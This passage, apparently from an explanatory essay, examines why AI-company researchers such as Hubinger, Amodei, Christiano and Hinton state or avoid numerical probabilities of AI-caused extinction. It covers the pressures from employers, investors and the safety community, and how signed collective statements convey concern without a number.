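That answer does not help Hubinger, who stayed. But an advertisement would be unlikely to admit that the company has no plan for controlling its main product. The reaction also did not seem like one a marketing department would want. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called for the share sale to wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The sale went ahead in November. According to Nolan, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and later fell closer to $1 trillion. These figures do not show whether the warnings raised or lowered the price, because nobody knows what investors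 would have paid without them.

A researcher could plausibly believe in a 10% chance of extinction and keep working on AI. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that many AI researchers expect the first company to build superintelligence to be able to stop all the others. A researcher who believes this, and trusts her own company more than its rivals, has a reason to help it build superintelligence first. Even if she sincerely believes the probability she states, stating it can still help her employer.

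The charge of irresponsibility applies whatever Hubinger's motives are. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when the head of alignment science says "10%", most people assume he has relevant expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study during the COVID pandemic, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold does not object to public warnings that explain what could go wrong, but calls it "wildly irresponsible" to attach a number that has no basis.

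Other critics objected to the content of the warnings. Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon did not tell people what to do about the danger.

Gold seems right about how people hear the number. Axios notes that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, while almost nobody outside it would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. But leaving out the number makes it harder to know what the speaker believes. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke of "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Someone who puts the risk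 at one in a million could say the same. Hubinger's number may be a poor guide to the danger, but people can learn much more about the speaker's beliefs from it than from Clark's phrase.

### Pressures in both directions

A researcher at an AI company who is considering a public estimate may feel pressure from several groups, and most of them could push either way:

| Source of pressure | Reasons to state a higher number | Reasons to state a lower number |
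|---|---|---|
| Employer | The company presents itself as the one that takes the danger seriously | Managers may dislike headlines about their product killing everyone |
| Share sale | Investors may take danger as a sign of power | Politicians may delay the sale or regulate the company |
| Colleagues | A low number looks naive in a worried team | A high number looks hysterical in a calm one |
| Safety community | A low number looks like an excuse for building the technology | An extreme number may discredit the cause |
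| Critics | They may call a low number complacent | They may call a high number hype |
| Audience | Alarming numbers spread and may move governments to act | People may panic or stop listening |

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential investors, shows some of the pressure it is under. In it, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, so we can't infer from this warning how likely Anthropic's managers think such a catastrophe is. Anthropic also said that its position on safety could bring "political backlash", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026). The company was already in court with the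 Pentagon over military use of its models, so it had good reason to avoid another dispute in Washington.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given staff reasons both to sound sober and to publish alarming numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticises people who discussed AI risk in 2023 and 2024 with "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and says a backlash was inevitable. An employee who reads this may decide to sound sober. But in 2025 Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger was therefore not the first person at the company to publish an alarming number, although extinction is a narrower event than things going badly. Amodei's precedent made a figure above 10% safer to state and may also have made such figures seem normal.

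Pressure from the safety community grew during 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A researcher with friends in that community would find it awkward to work for Anthropic and call the risk small. In his post, Hubinger conceded the danger and defended Anthropic's efforts. He may have written this to satisfy both his employer and the safety community, or because he believed it.

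Nobody has measured any of these pressures, so we cannot calculate their combined effect. A reader who knows only that Hubinger works for Anthropic cannot tell whether to adjust his figure up or down. The pressures also affect who speaks at all. An Anthropic employee who puts the risk at 0.1% had little to gain by saying so in reply to Coxon, so the replies that newspapers reported are a poor guide to what the other employees think.

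### Whether researchers became more outspoken

If a well-known researcher publishes a high probability and keeps his job, his colleagues may feel safer doing the same. Three weeks after Hubinger's post, The Straits Times still described him as an Anthropic safety researcher. Some people published estimates in the following weeks. In October Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence. But these later estimates don't show that Hubinger's post made anyone bolder, because Irving might have said the same in August if asked.

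Christiano's wording changed in the opposite direction. In 2023 he published a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future by then. In September 2026 he wrote of a "meaningful risk" and said that most people "could die". His new board seat may have made him more careful, or he may have thought a short post was the wrong place for a table of probabilities. The wording does not show whether his estimate had changed.

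Hinton's case is similarly hard to interpret. In March 2023, while he still worked at Google, he said only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He left that spring to speak freely about the risks, and later gave percentages. Working at Google may have limited what he said, but his opinions were also changing quickly. In the March interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less.

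### Signatures without numbers

Researchers can also warn the public without stating a probability, by signing a collective statement. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists estimates by people who signed it, including these:

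| Signatory | Year of estimate | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% |
| Jan Leike | 2023 | Between 10% and 90% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2023 | 70% |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | More than 80% |

The estimates concern different events, so some of the variation comes from definitions. Most are higher than the medians of 5% and 10% in AI Impacts' confidential survey, but the page's compilers selected estimates to show how worried experts are. The page does not include the estimate of Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has put the risk below 0.01%.

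All of these people could sign the same sentence because it doesn't specify how large the risk is. Someone who puts it at 1% could sign too, since a 1% chance of extinction is easily bad enough to rank with pandemics. Signers can also change their estimates without withdrawing their signatures. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his estimate had been about 20% two years earlier, and he could have signed the sentence honestly at either time. If he had published the 20%, he would have had to revise it in public.

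In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wrote of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them, but gave no probability and did not mention extinction. By September, roughly 1,400 people had signed, according to The Next Web. Without the dates of the extra signatures, nobody can tell whether Coxon's resignation prompted them.

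The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An engineer whose chief executive has signed a statement is unlikely to get into trouble for signing it, and journalists are unlikely to single her out from more than a thousand names. But her signature is also weaker evidence of what she thinks, because she may have signed to agree with her boss. Only 76 of the 1,171 signers added a personal comment. Some comments went much further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI's ability to create better AI reaches a critical point, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The rest of the signers may have had nothing to add, or may have been willing to endorse the statement only as part of a group.

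John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An engineer who worries in private may assume that her colleagues do not. A list of names corrects that assumption, though it does not show how worried anyone is.

A statement without a number can also unite people who disagree about the risk. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and accuses it of recklessly trying to amass power. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signers as a "rare coalition". They include Marcus, who knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who has put the probability of catastrophe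 above 90%. Their signatures show that both distrust Anthropic, but not how much they disagree about the chance of extinction.
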